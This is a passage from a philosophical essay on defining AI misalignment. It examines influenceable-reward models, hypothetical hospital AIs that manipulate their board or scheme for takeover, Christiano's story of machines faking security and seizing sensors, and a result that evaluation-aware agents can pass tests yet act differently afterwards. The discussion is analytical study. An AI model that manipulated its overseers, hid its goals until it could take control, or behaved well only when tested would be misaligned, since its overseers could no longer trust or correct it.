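Because of the random assignment, the experimental result can't be due to people who already liked AI talking to it more. It is less clear that the participants' underlying wants changed, since some may have discovered that the AI was a better listener than they had assumed.

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) adds influence on people to a standard mathematical model of decision-making, the Markov decision process. In the standard model, the AI takes an action *a* in state *s*, and the world moves to a new state *s′*. An unchanging reward function R(*s*, *a*, *s′*) scores each step, and the AI looks for the policy, or rule for choosing actions, with the highest expected total reward.

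In their version, a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, the person also has a cognitive state θ. This includes her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects how she scores events. Two things change:

- The AI's action affects both the world and the person, with probabilities T(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*).
- The score depends on her state when she gives it, so R becomes R<sub>θ</sub>(*s*, *a*, *s′*).

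The same event can now have two scores, and the model has no rule for which one the AI should maximise. In one example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Ordinary Bob never wants to see them, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist, while conspiracy-theorist Bob always wants to see them, even if he were to stop believing them. No policy is best by both sets of preferences, which makes the case "normatively ambiguous".

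Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing how a person develops with how she would have developed if the AI had done nothing. A way of scoring the AI creates an incentive for influence if every top-scoring policy makes her develop differently than she would have if the AI had done nothing.

### Walks and the video feed

Suppose Ruth rates a day of walking at 6 and a day of watching a video feed at 2. If her AI leaves her alone, she goes for walks. If it pushes the feed, she watches it all day, and by evening her tastes have changed and she rates feed days at 10 and walking days at 3.

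The AI should leave Ruth alone if we use her initial ratings, which are 6 for walks and 2 for the feed. It should push the feed if we judge each outcome by the ratings she ends up with, because she would then rate the feed 10, compared with 6 for walks if left alone. The comparison uses 6 rather than the 3 she would give walks after being influenced, because her ratings don't change if the AI leaves her alone. A rule that requires both the original and the influenced Ruth to approve rejects the feed, because the original Ruth prefers walks by 6 to 2, even though the influenced Ruth prefers the feed by 10 to 3.

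Carroll and colleagues compare eight notions of alignment, each of which is a different answer to the question of whose ratings count. Applied to Ruth, they give these results:

| Notion of alignment | Whose ratings count | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | Each day, those of the person living through it | Pushes the feed if it plans at least three days ahead |
| Final reward | Those of the person at the end | Pushes the feed |
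| Initial reward | Those of the person at the start | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | Those of the person she would have become without the AI | Leaves her alone |
| Constrained real-time reward | As for real-time reward, but the AI must not alter how her preferences develop | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | Today's person, with no thought for tomorrow | Leaves her alone, unless she already prefers the feed |
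| Privileged reward | One version of her that the designers consider correct | Depends on which version they choose |
| ParetoUD | Every version of her that the AI could bring about | Leaves her alone |

The three days in the first row come from adding up the ratings. On the first day, Ruth still has her old tastes, so the feed scores 2 and a walk would have scored 6. From then on, the feed scores 10 a day, while a walk would still have scored 6. The totals are equal at 12 after two days, and the feed leads 22 to 18 after three.

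### Why none of the eight is satisfactory

The first two notions reward the AI for making people easier to please. Carroll and colleagues think that recommender systems trained over long periods come close to real-time reward, because they count clicks and other engagement as it happens. They prove for a simple class of cases that an AI maximising real-time reward will change a person if it plans far enough ahead and the person's average rating is sufficiently higher after the change than it could be without it.

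Final reward is even more permissive, because it gives no weight to the earlier person's objections. The paper compares it to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual method of training chatbots, in which people read a model's answers and then say which they prefer. A model can do well under this method by flattering the raters or hiding information from them.

Shortening the AI's horizon makes slow forms of influence less worthwhile, but other forms remain. Clickbait, for example, gets a good response today but makes people trust the recommendations less later. A myopic AI ignores this loss of trust, which an AI that plans ahead can take into account.

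Sticking to a person's initial ratings can trap them, though it looks safer. If Ruth had started out preferring the feed, the AI would keep her on it. If she somehow recovered her taste for walking, the AI would lead her back to the feed, because it would still use her old ratings. Asking her again every so often may not help, because if the AI has kept her on the feed, she will say she likes it.

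Using a person's initial ratings can also favour changing them into someone who hates the result. Derek, a character adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He isn't pursuing this ambition, but his AI could motivate him to. The AI makes him a poet and keeps encouraging him to continue, even though he dislikes being one, because it goes by what he wanted at the start. Natural shifts reward has the same result, since Derek would have kept his ambition if the AI had done nothing.

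Under constrained real-time reward, the AI may not change how the person develops. Because θ includes beliefs, a tutor couldn't teach Ruth algebra unless she would have learned it anyway. In most of the paper's examples, the only optimal policy under this notion is to do nothing. Privileged reward works if the designers choose the right version of a person, but choosing that version is the original problem. Even if they choose correctly, the AI may have an incentive to turn the person into someone else, as it does with Derek.

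The paper's own proposal is ParetoUD, where UD means unambiguous desirability. A policy has this property if every version of the person rates it at least as highly as the AI doing nothing. Among the policies that qualify, the AI must choose one that it can't improve for one version without making it worse for another. This allows some useful help. If the AI found Ruth a prettier route, which her original self rated 7 and her influenced self rated 4, both would prefer it to her usual walk. But the rule protects her by giving a veto to every version of her that the AI could produce, including a fanatic who would exist only if the AI manipulated her. The more ways an AI has of changing people, the fewer policies may qualify, and often the only one is doing nothing.

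Suppose instead that Ruth starts out rating the feed 6 and walks 2, and after the AI coaxes her, she rates walks 10 and the feed 3. The arithmetic is the same, so ParetoUD forbids the AI from coaxing her outdoors, even though many people would want it to. Carroll and colleagues likewise point out that influencing Bob can seem desirable if we keep the numbers but change the story.

The paper concludes that designers face a trade-off. They can limit an AI to helping where the benefit is unambiguous and risk it doing very little, or they can decide which kinds of influence are acceptable and risk getting it wrong. Better data about people's preferences wouldn't remove the trade-off, which arises even though the model assumes we already know how a person would rate everything in every state of mind. Still, the paper is cautiously optimistic, because people often manage to help each other acceptably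 without a theory of how to do it.

### Proposals since 2024

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, object that ParetoUD would probably recommend inaction in many real situations. They regard influence on people's preferences as unavoidable, so they try to limit it. They would let an AI pursue its best estimate of someone's wellbeing within five constraints:

- Inner coherence: it doesn't create too much conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values.
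- Reflective endorsement: she doesn't look back at the end and wish that things had gone differently.
- Bounded influence: it doesn't move her preferences too far or too fast from a baseline, such as how they would have developed with minimal intervention.
- Epistemic integrity: it doesn't make the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate.
- Empowerment: when it is unsure what she wants, it keeps her options open.

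Reflective endorsement wouldn't protect Ruth from the feed, because it depends on her judgment at the end, when she rates the feed 10. Epistemic integrity wouldn't protect her either if she has no false beliefs about the feed. Her protection would then depend mostly on bounded influence. If we measure how far she moves by adding up the changes in her ratings, the total is 11 points, 8 for the feed and 3 for walks, which a strict limit would rule out.

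The formula for bounded influence adds up a person's distance from the baseline at every step. If each step is a day, a permanent change of one point would use up a budget of 100 in 100 days, even if the change were learning to enjoy walking. When an AI serves the same people indefinitely, any lasting change will eventually exceed any fixed budget unless the baseline changes too. Kanwal and Tran leave the choice of baseline open, but suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline for education. They also admit that comparing people with how they would be without intervention is inadequate if their existing preferences reflect addiction, discrimination or violence.

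Some research on personal assistants is only about keeping up with changes in what the user wants. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (2026) describes an agent that remembers a user's preferences and updates them when, for example, the user has a new favourite drink. *HorizonBench* (2026) tests whether models can keep up with such changes, and marks an answer as wrong if it fits the user's old preference. This is reasonable in the benchmark, where a life event causes every change, but it would be less reasonable if the assistant had caused the change.

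*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) argues that we have to know why someone's moral preferences changed before deciding how an AI should respond, because developers should take account of a legitimate change but may want to ignore an illegitimate one. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, a workshop paper, argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones. Following either paper's advice therefore requires a way to tell which changes are legitimate.

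### Would the person have agreed beforehand?

One proposal is that a change in what a person wants is legitimate if they would have endorsed the process beforehand. The eight notions can't express this directly, because each version of a person in the model rates events but not the change from one version to another. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest letting people rate such changes too.

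The proposal would help with Ruth because it can distinguish her two cases even though the ratings are the same. When she loves walking, she might say that she doesn't want to come to like the feed. In the reversed story, she might say that she would like to become someone who enjoys walks, and that the AI is welcome to nag her.

A man who books therapy for his drinking is asking somebody to change what he wants, so the proposal counts the change as legitimate. It works less well for Charlie, another example from the 2024 paper, who endorses his own unhealthy thought patterns. A therapy chatbot that went by his initial ratings would encourage those patterns. If Charlie's pessimism also makes him think treatment is pointless, he will refuse it beforehand, and the proposal will count even a successful treatment as illegitimate. We could ask what he would endorse if he were well informed and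 thinking clearly, but somebody would then have to decide what that is, which brings back the worry about paternalism.

*Education.* An adult who signs up for an opera course can't know which operas she will come to love, but she can agree to the lessons and leave if she dislikes them. It therefore makes more sense to ask her to endorse the process than the result. A six-year-old can't give informed agreement to ten years of school and might well refuse. Most people still consider school a legitimate influence, so the proposal needs an exception for children or an adult to agree on their behalf. Even older students may reject a teaching method they would otherwise have wanted because they believe an inaccurate folk theory. Kanwal and Tran report that, in their earlier research, such theories could shape students' preferences about education, and that correcting the theories changed the preferences.

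*Gradual habituation.* Suppose the AI shows Ruth a little more of the feed each week, and her rating of it rises by one point a month for eight months, from 2 to 10. At the start of each month, the AI asks whether she minds the next small change, and she says no. If it had described all eight months of changes at the beginning, she would have refused. The followers of the superintelligent messiah also endorsed every step.

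Asking about the whole process at the start seems better, but someone would have to predict where the process will lead, and the earliest Ruth would have authority over her later selves. In another of the paper's examples, Alice asks her AI to help her be healthier and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard this and order fast food. The original Alice would have objected if the AI had soothed her worries about her health because that made her easier to satisfy. She probably would not have objected if she had changed her mind after recovering her health and thinking the matter over. The AI needs to know what caused the change before it can decide which instruction to follow.

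The answer also depends on how we describe the process. Ruth might accept "recommendations that suit your tastes" but refuse "videos that will make you lose interest in walking", even if the videos were the same. Her agreement should count only if she knows why the AI is choosing them and what effect it expects them to have. Agreeing to talk to an AI every day, as the people in the 28-day study did, doesn't mean agreeing to a weaker preference for talking to humans.

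Under these conditions, prior endorsement is a fairly good test for adults who understand what will happen to them. It helps if they can also stop partway through, since nobody can foresee everything about a long process. But being able to stop is weak protection against habituation, because an influence that makes Ruth enjoy the feed also removes her wish to stop.

The test also requires a time before the influence began, which the hospital board's original members had. But someone who grew up reading the AI's reports and joined the board in its thirtieth year might always have thought that short waits were the mark of a good hospital, and we couldn't ask what she wanted before the AI began to influence her.

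## Whether an AI that never defies its overseers can be misaligned

The second hospital AI has never refused an order in thirty years. Whether it is misaligned depends on the definition, and existing definitions differ most on AIs that never openly disobey.

### Five accounts of misalignment

We could call an AI misaligned because of:

1. Its outcomes: it makes things go badly for the people it affects.
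2. Its behaviour: it does things its designers didn't intend, because something is wrong with its objectives.
3. Its motives: it isn't trying to do what its overseers want.
4. Its response to objections: it would resist its overseers, or find a way around them, if they objected to what it was doing.
5. The source of its approval: it won its overseers' approval by improper means, such as manipulation.

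The behaviour account follows Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). On his definition, an AI that loses money because it misjudged a share price has done something unintended, but it isn't misaligned if it was trying to make money. Misaligned behaviour is more like an employee stealing from the company than giving a bad presentation. Carlsmith leaves "intended" vague and notes that designers may have no intentions about some situations, such as a robot encountering an asteroid. In those cases, he suggests asking whether the behaviour would be unwanted. The hospital AI's designers may never have considered whether it should influence what the board wants, so we would have to ask whether they would have minded.

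The motive account is Christiano's definition from *Clarifying "AI Alignment"*, which he calls intent alignment in the AXRP interview. Carlsmith points out that such an AI must act on something like a hypothesis about what its overseers want, and that wanting the same things as they do isn't enough.

Suppose a new study convinces the board that aftercare is important after all. An AI that was trying to do what the board wants would revise its view of the board's wishes and hire more nurses. The second AI would start rearranging the reports. Its goal of throughput had matched the board's, but it would have had that goal whatever the board wanted. By the motive account, it is therefore misaligned even in years like year ten, when every instruction suits it.

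### Four hospital AIs

We can compare the accounts by applying them to four AIs, none of which ever openly defies its board.

- The honest servant is the AI in the first country. It tells the board the bad news, and it closes the maternity ward if the board insists.
- The self-interested manipulator is the AI in the second country, which steers the board towards throughput.
- The benevolent manipulator wants patients to live long and healthy lives. It believes, correctly, that the board would rather spend money on impressive buildings than on vaccines, so it frightens the members with the worst cases of measles it can find until they want the vaccines. If they objected to this, it would apologise and look for a subtler method.
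- The schemer also wants throughput, but it runs good hospitals and reports on them honestly, because it expects the board to replace it otherwise. It is waiting for a chance to take permanent control, and the chance never comes.

| Account | Honest servant | Self-interested manipulator | Benevolent manipulator | Schemer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcomes | Aligned, except when the board insists on a harmful order | Misaligned | Aligned | Aligned |
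| Behaviour, in the situations that arise | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned |
| Motives | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Misaligned |
| Response to objections | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned while the board can replace it, misaligned otherwise |
| Source of approval | Aligned | Misaligned | Misaligned | Aligned, unless hiding its goal is improper |

The self-interested manipulator is misaligned on every account, but only because we count what happens to patients among the outcomes. If we judged outcomes by whether the board got what it wanted, this AI would become aligned before year ten.

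The outcome account also implies, oddly, that the benevolent manipulator is more aligned than the honest servant in the maternity ward case. The honest servant closes the ward on the board's orders, and some mothers and babies suffer. The manipulator would have tricked the board into keeping it open. We can accept this result if we only want "aligned" to mean that an AI does good. But the board made the mistake about the ward, and the honest servant did what a servant should. Christiano likewise treats working out the right thing to do as a separate problem from alignment.

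By Christiano's definition, the benevolent manipulator is misaligned even if it gives the board members what they want deep down, because an aligned AI also tries to do what people want while it is finding out their preferences. In his example, an assistant who doesn't know whether to buy apples or oranges should consider how much the choice matters and how annoying it would be to ask. The benevolent manipulator knows that the board members would refuse to let it frighten them, but it frightens them anyway.

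The schemer is harder to classify than the table suggests, because it does try to do what the board wants, as a means to keeping its job. If that is enough for alignment, the schemer is aligned until it acts against the board. To count it as misaligned before then, the motive account has to consider an AI's ultimate goals. This creates another difficulty, because a plumber whose ultimate goal is money can still be a good plumber.

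### A chance that never comes

Carlsmith's distinction between full and practical alignment helps with the schemer. An AI is fully aligned if it wouldn't engage in misaligned behaviour on any input that the basic physical conditions of our universe allow, and practically aligned if it doesn't do so on any input it actually receives. Inputs are information that reaches the AI through the channels its designers intended. Altering its internal workings doesn't count, just as, in Carlsmith's comparison, a soldier can be loyal even if some brain surgery would make him disloyal.

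One of his examples is an AI that runs an electricity grid for two towns. Its designers want it to supply both, but in certain storms a fault in its objectives makes it supply only one. If no such storm ever comes, the AI is practically but not fully aligned. The schemer is in the same position. For example, it would take over if the off switch failed during an election, when nobody had the authority to replace it, but the switch never fails.

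Carlsmith writes that practical alignment is what we ultimately care about. He also thinks that building an AI that would harm people in some possible circumstances is at least a red flag. These views are compatible because full alignment guarantees practical alignment without anyone having to predict or control what the AI will encounter. With the schemer, the board relies on the switch without knowing it. A historian who could see all thirty years would find nothing wrong with the schemer's conduct, but the board in year five has to decide whether to keep the AI without seeing the years ahead.

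The account based on objections has the same ambiguity. If the board objects to something in ordinary circumstances, the schemer changes it at once, because it would lose its job if it refused. It would ignore the same objection if it could get away with it. The account therefore has to include circumstances in which it could, but if it included every physically possible circumstance, almost everybody would count as misaligned. An honest nurse might falsify a chart if somebody threatened her children, and we wouldn't call her a schemer. Her motive differs from the schemer's, because she would be acting under extreme pressure while the schemer is looking forward to its opportunity. This suggests that the account based on objections depends partly on the motive account.

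### Christiano's failure story

In 2021, Christiano wrote a story in which machines keep people content for a long time and the result is a catastrophe. People hand over factories, investments and defence to machine-learning systems whose work they can't follow, so they judge the systems by results. The early failures are crude. A financial adviser puts its client's money into a Ponzi scheme, and a factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue that doesn't exist. People respond by penalising any fraud they later discover and by adding cameras, sensors and more auditors.

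The systems learn to avoid anything that would eventually lead to a report of trouble. For years, people are healthier and happier in every way they can measure. Some worry that they no longer understand what the systems are doing, but the harm isn't clear. In the end, the systems take over the sensors and data centres, replace the records with images of perfect news, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

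A reader asked which of the machines were misaligned, since the disaster might have come from how they interacted. Christiano answered that they all were. Each machine was looking for plans whose results people would judge to be good in hindsight, and none of them cared whether people got what they wanted. They also did things they could easily have predicted their operators wouldn't want. For example, a defence system let invaders take a city as long as the invaders helped keep up the appearance of security. He said aligned systems would have explained the risks to people.

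Christiano's story is deliberately more pessimistic than what he expects. The people in it still want real safety while the machines give them only the appearance of it, whereas by year ten the hospital board wants what it is getting. The hospital AI could no longer predict that the board would object to the hospitals, so one of Christiano's reasons for calling his machines misaligned wouldn't apply. His other reason still would, because the AI doesn't care whether the board gets what it wants.

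### Unintended goals that are cheap to satisfy

If any AI with an unintended ultimate goal counts as misaligned, the word will cover some AIs that nobody needs to fear. Redwood Research's 2026 post *The case for satiating cheaply-satisfied AI preferences* compares some unintended goals to hunger. Hunger is compatible with being a good person, though it isn't a wish to do good. Almost anyone would lie or steal if that were the only way to eat, so stable societies give people honest ways to get food. The post proposes that developers similarly give AIs things they want that take few resources to provide, as long as they don't catch the AIs behaving dangerously.

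Suppose an AI wants a high score on each task. Its developers can give it nearly full marks every time, with a small bonus for good work so that it still makes an effort. Redwood suggests aiming for a guaranteed reward that the AI values about 99% as much as the best cheap thing it could get by subverting its developers. If it has no other unintended goals, it then has no reason to attempt a takeover unless

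chance of success > 0.99 × the probability it gives to the developers keeping their promise.

An AI that is 90% sure its developers will give it what it wants would need about an 89% chance of success before it tried to defy them. An AI that expected nothing from them might try with a much lower chance.

A hospital AI that wanted only a good mark in its annual review, and knew it would get one, would be misaligned by a strict version of the motive account. But it would have little reason to manipulate the board or hide anything. The schemer wants the hospitals themselves, and the board can't give it those without losing a lot. So an AI can have a goal that nobody intended without turning against its overseers. Whether it turns against them depends on what other people would lose if it achieved the goal, and on whether it can do so honestly.

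Redwood admits the proposal has limits. If nine tenths of an AI's unintended motivation is for good marks and a tenth is for power, satisfying its desire for good marks leaves power as its main unintended goal. It is also hard to find out what an AI wants. When the post's author tried the procedure on Claude 4.6 Opus, the model generally denied having preferences of its own. And an AI vastly more powerful than humanity might take control however well people treated it, so the arrangement can't be expected to last forever.

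### The argument that the label is empty

The goal in the last example was harmless because it had little effect on what the AI did. A sceptic could go further and say that *no* hidden difference matters if the overseers stay satisfied. The argument runs as follows:

1. The overseers are satisfied forever.
2. Nothing they observe ever differs from what they would have observed under an aligned AI.
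3. Only differences that someone observes or feels matter.
4. So the AI is not misaligned in any sense that matters.

The sceptic can admit that the AIs have different motives. He claims that the difference doesn't matter.

We can grant the first step because it is part of the example, though overseers may be satisfied only because they have adapted to what they get. The second step is true of some AIs but false of the self-interested manipulator, because the board reads different reports and visits different wards than it would under the honest servant. The board never notices, since it has nothing to compare them with. Similarly, someone who grew up in a house with lead pipes never observes the childhood she would have had with copper ones, but her childhood was still different. The board can't tell which AI it has, but that doesn't mean its experience is the same with either.

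The second step requires an AI like the schemer, or one that lets the hospitals decay while sending the board exactly the reports that the honest servant would have written about good hospitals. In the hospital case, the third step doesn't follow from the second, because the second is about what the *overseers* observe and the third is about what *anyone* observes or feels. A patient who comes back with an infected wound feels the difference even if the board never hears of him. The argument leaves out harm to third parties unless we add that they are no worse off either.

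Manipulation may also cause losses that nobody feels. Under the honest servant, the board might have discovered the problem with aftercare, argued about it, and chosen to spend more, a choice the manipulator never lets it make. If the extra spending would have saved lives, the loss affects somebody's experience. If it would have made no difference to anyone's health or happiness, we can say that the board has still lost something only if we reject the third step.

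### The experience machine

Nozick's experience machine tests the third step. In his 1989 version, you decide whether to plug in for the rest of your life, and once you're plugged in, you don't remember doing so. Friendly aliens provide the machines, and other people can use them too, so you needn't stay outside to help anyone. If only experiences matter to how well your life goes, you should plug in.

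Most people say they wouldn't. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that 84% of the people Dan Weijers asked about Nozick's earlier version refused, as did 71% in a study by Hindriks and Douven that used a shorter version. These answers can't prove that contact with reality is good in itself, since most people could be wrong. The better argument is that the value of reality best explains why so many people care about it.

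Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, instead attributes the refusals to status quo bias, an irrational preference for leaving things as they are. To test this, the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine that they were already in a machine and could leave. In one version, only 13% chose to leave. Weijers tried to weaken the bias by asking people to choose for a stranger who had already spent half his life in a machine, and 55% chose the machine. De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, adds that risk aversion may influence the answers.

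De Brigard's samples were small, and both he and Weijers questioned students. Weijers also found that about a third of those who refused to plug in had ignored the rules of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. Still, the results make it hard to treat the usual refusal as a refutation of the third step, though they don't show that the step is true. Even with the bias reduced, 45% of people chose reality for a stranger who would have enjoyed the machine more.

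The board in year ten is closer to De Brigard's subjects than to Nozick's, because it is already living with the AI's version of the hospitals. If someone offered to replace the AI with an honest one, the members would probably decline. But the experiments suggest that people tend to stay where they are, whether in an illusion or in reality, so the board's wish to keep its AI is poor evidence that it has lost nothing.

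Another difference, unrelated to bias, is that Nozick's subject chooses whether to enter, while nobody asked the board in year one whether it wanted to.

### The kindly master

A theory of political freedom offers another reason to reject the third step. *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (Pettit 2024) compares three views of what makes a choice unfree. On the first, which Pettit attributes to Thomas Hobbes, a choice is unfree only if something prevents the person from doing what she prefers. Isaiah Berlin pointed out that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. On Berlin's own view, a choice is free only if every option is open, including those the person doesn't want.

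Pettit thinks this isn't enough, because there may be a doorkeeper who could shut a door whenever he liked. A slave with a kindly master might do as he pleased all his life, but only because the master let him. Pettit says such a master has standby control. On his "republican" view, a person is free only if they are not subject to another's will, even a benevolent one. He calls this freedom non-domination.

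On Hobbes's view, the year-ten board is entirely free, since nothing stops it from getting what it prefers, but on Berlin's view it isn't. Pettit counts deception and manipulation as hindrances because they misrepresent a person's options, and the AI misrepresented aftercare by making it look unimportant. The board doesn't become free by ceasing to want aftercare, just as the prisoner doesn't become free by ceasing to want to leave. A manipulator has already closed a door, so we can explain what is wrong with it without appealing to the doorkeeper.

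Pettit's doorkeeper example also applies to AIs that have done nothing wrong. An honest AI might be so persuasive that it could talk the board into anything in an hour, though it never does. The board's choices would still depend on the AI's goodwill, so by Pettit's standard the AI would dominate the board, even though it may be aligned on all five accounts. Domination therefore can't be what distinguishes a misaligned AI from an aligned one. Pettit's view does give the board a complaint even if it feels no difference, but the board could have the same complaint about an aligned AI as about a misaligned one.

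It also suggests a different remedy. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains, republicans want to make a master less of a master, not just a better person. For the hospital board, that could mean employing inspectors who don't depend on the AI, or controlling the AI's power in advance. In an example of Pettit's, Andrea gives Bob the key to her drinks cupboard and tells him to return it only on twenty-four hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over Andrea, but he doesn't dominate her, because he answers to her for how he uses that power. The first board could likewise order the AI to keep readmissions on page one, and allow later boards to change this only after a year's notice.

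Pettit's standard requires an agent who has control, so it might exclude a report-writing program with no plan. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination describes a broader idea that theorists tend to share, in which both systems and agents can have this sort of power.

Critics such as Robert Goodin, Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer have objected that non-domination is only a name for being secure against interference. They could say that a slave with a kindly master is worse off than a free man because the master might change his mind. This objection is especially strong here, since we have stipulated that the honest servant will never interfere. The republican has to reply that having a master is bad even when the master is certain to remain kind. Many people would agree, but someone who already accepts the third step won't, because it is hard to say what the slave would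 feel or observe that a free man wouldn't.

### Replies from the hedonist and the pragmatist

Hedonists about wellbeing think that only pleasure and pain make a life go well or badly for the person living it. They can criticise the self-interested manipulator, because patients suffer under it. But if the schemer leaves everybody feeling exactly as they would have under the honest servant, hedonists will say that nobody is worse off.

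She can also explain why this sounds wrong. The philosopher Shelly Kagan described a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, though they have been deceiving him for their own gain. Most of us think his life went worse than that of a man with the same experiences who really was loved. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer reply, in defence of hedonism, that our moral views are affecting our judgement. A real life contributes more to the world, which makes it morally better but not better for the man. Even someone who thinks hedonism is probably right has a reason to prefer the real life, because it is just as pleasant and would be the safer choice if hedonism turned out to be false.

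This is a good defence of hedonism, but it doesn't save the sceptic's argument, whose third step is that *nothing* matters unless someone observes or feels it. Hedonism is only a claim about what is good for a person, and most people care about more than that. A hedonist could think that the benevolent manipulator harmed nobody and still object to it because it lied. De Lazari-Radek and Singer's reply even depends on a moral difference between two lives that feel the same.

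The pragmatist argues that we use the word "misaligned" to pick out the AIs that people should correct, replace or refuse to build. If the board never has a reason to do any of these things, calling the AI misaligned serves no purpose. Someone might object that the AI could still turn on the board, but the pragmatist can answer that this changes the example, in which we agreed that it never would.

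That answer is correct, but nobody who has to use the word "misaligned" is ever in that position. The people choosing an AI for the hospitals don't know that its overseers will be satisfied forever, or that the schemer's chance will never come. Suppose they then copy the AI to a neighbouring country, where the board cares mostly about home births. The honest servant will find out what the new board wants, while the self-interested manipulator will start manipulating it. A difference in motives can have no visible effect in one place and large effects in another, so it is worth having a word for it. The pragmatist is right only about people looking back at a finished history, who could call the schemer misaligned but could no longer do anything about it.

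### Which accounts survive

The argument that the label is empty fails for both manipulators. The self-interested one harms patients, who notice, and both take decisions away from the board by misrepresenting its options. For the schemer, the argument succeeds only if we accept the third step in full and judge the case as it would look at the end of history. Some of the five accounts handle these cases better than others.

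We can judge from outcomes whether an AI has done harm, which is often what we most want to know. But outcomes are a poor guide to misalignment, because they make an AI that obeys a foolish order look misaligned and a manipulator that makes good choices look aligned. The behaviour account classes both manipulators as misaligned, provided we judge them by what the designers or the original board would have wanted, since the AI can change what later boards want. If we apply the account only to situations that actually arise, however, it misses the schemer, which would misbehave only in other situations.

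The question of what an AI would do if its overseers objected comes close to capturing what people want from a corrigible AI. But a successful manipulator prevents those objections from forming, so we have to ask about the objections its overseers would have if they knew what it was doing. How the benevolent manipulator won the board's approval explains why the board can complain about it even though the patients are thriving. The source of approval explains less about the schemer, which earned most of its approval with good hospitals.

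Only the motive account separates the honest servant from the other three without relying on a particular history or a lucky choice of circumstances. So it is reasonable to keep calling an AI aligned when it is trying to do what its overseers want, and to count the year-ten manipulator as misaligned although it has never disobeyed. Whether an AI is aligned doesn't determine how dangerous it is, since a misaligned one may want only a good mark, and a perfectly aligned one may have more power over the board than anybody should. This definition is also hard for the board to apply, because an AI's motives are much harder to observe than its waiting times.

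## When two AIs look the same to their overseers

The hospital board can't see an AI's motives, so it has to infer them from evidence such as reports, ward visits and budgets. This works only if an AI with good motives would tend to produce different evidence from one with bad motives.

Let θ and θ′ be two hypotheses about the AI, for example that it is the honest servant and that it is the schemer. The hypotheses are observationally equivalent for an observer if

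P(D | θ) = P(D | θ′) for every dataset D that the observer can obtain.

Here P(D | θ) is the probability of getting the data D if θ is true. D might be thirty annual reports, or an AI's answers to an inspector's questions. If the equation holds, whatever the board finds was equally likely under either hypothesis, so it gives the board no reason to prefer one to the other.

Under this definition, whether two AIs are equivalent depends on the overseer. A nurse and a board member can obtain different data, so two AIs may be equivalent for the board member but not for the nurse.

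Evidence can also rule out many possibilities without settling the question. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, somebody spends $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each. She can't have bought six oranges, but she might have bought one orange and eight apples, or two oranges and six apples. Similarly, thirty years of obedience rule out an AI that openly defies the board from the start, but are consistent with several other kinds of AI.

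### Four ways of looking the same

When people say that two AIs look the same, they could mean any of these things:

- **The same record so far.** The AIs would have produced the same reports and decisions up to now. Next year's report could still differ.
- **The same results on every feasible test.** Nothing the overseers could do with their time, money and instruments would reveal a difference. The AIs may still act differently where no test can reach.
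- **The same conduct forever.** The AIs do the same things in every situation that actually arises, whether or not anyone is watching.
- **The same conduct in all counterfactual situations.** The AIs would also do the same things in every situation that could have arisen but didn't.

The schemer acts like the honest servant for as long as the hospitals exist, because its chance to take control never comes. But the board might have been able to stage a fake chance, say by pretending that the off switch had failed during an election. If the schemer fell for it, the test would reveal a difference that thirty years of ordinary conduct never did. By contrast, an AI that neglects patients only on night shifts that no inspector can visit passes every feasible test, even though its conduct differs from the honest servant's every night.

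An AI that matched the honest servant in every counterfactual situation would never do anything the honest servant wouldn't. We might then doubt that there are two hypotheses to choose between. Frost-Arnold and Magnus (2010) discuss a similar idea in science, the "identical rivals response", which treats apparent rivals as different formulations of a single theory. For AIs, this response is reasonable if we care only about conduct. It is less convincing on the motive account of misalignment, because two programs can produce the same outputs for different reasons.

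### A theorem about tests

In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) considers AIs that get the same results on a set of tests. Each test is an exchange between a tester and an AI. The AI's actions can depend on the exchange so far and on a signal, such as the wording of its instructions, that gives some information about whether it is being tested. Santos-Grueiro calls dependence on this signal evaluation awareness, though the AI doesn't have to know what a test is.

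The theorem has three assumptions:

1. The tester observes only a finite set of exchanges.
2. The space of hypotheses is rich enough to include AIs whose behaviour depends on the signal.
3. At least two of the hypotheses agree on every exchange the tester can observe and disagree on some of the others.

It follows that no test limited to those exchanges can show which of the two hypotheses is true.

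To prove this, we calculate the probability of an exchange by multiplying the probabilities of the tester's moves and the AI's actions. The tester follows the same procedure under both hypotheses, and by assumption the AI acts the same way. Suppose an inspector picks one of two wards at random, and either AI would show her an accurate chart with probability 0.98. Under both hypotheses, the probability that she picks the first ward and sees an accurate chart is 0.5 × 0.98, or 0.49. Every other exchange also has the same probability under both hypotheses, so the tester is equally likely to calculate any given score.

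Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulation in which agents cross a small grid containing lava. During tests, blue guardrails always surround the bridge. After testing, they appear only half the time. One agent avoids lava either way. The other minimizes its steps and keeps to the safe path only when it detects plenty of guardrails. In 100,000 test runs each, the first agent failed 0.009% of the time and the second 0.008%. Under the later conditions, the first failed 0.024% of the time and the second 48.381%.

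The theorem doesn't distinguish between an agent that exploits the guardrails and one that simply can't work out what to do without them. Santos-Grueiro also denies that testing is useless or that good behaviour implies deception. Tests find failures and measure performance in the situations they cover. If we knew an AI was too simple to react to its context, tests might even be enough to identify it.

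### How much the theorem adds

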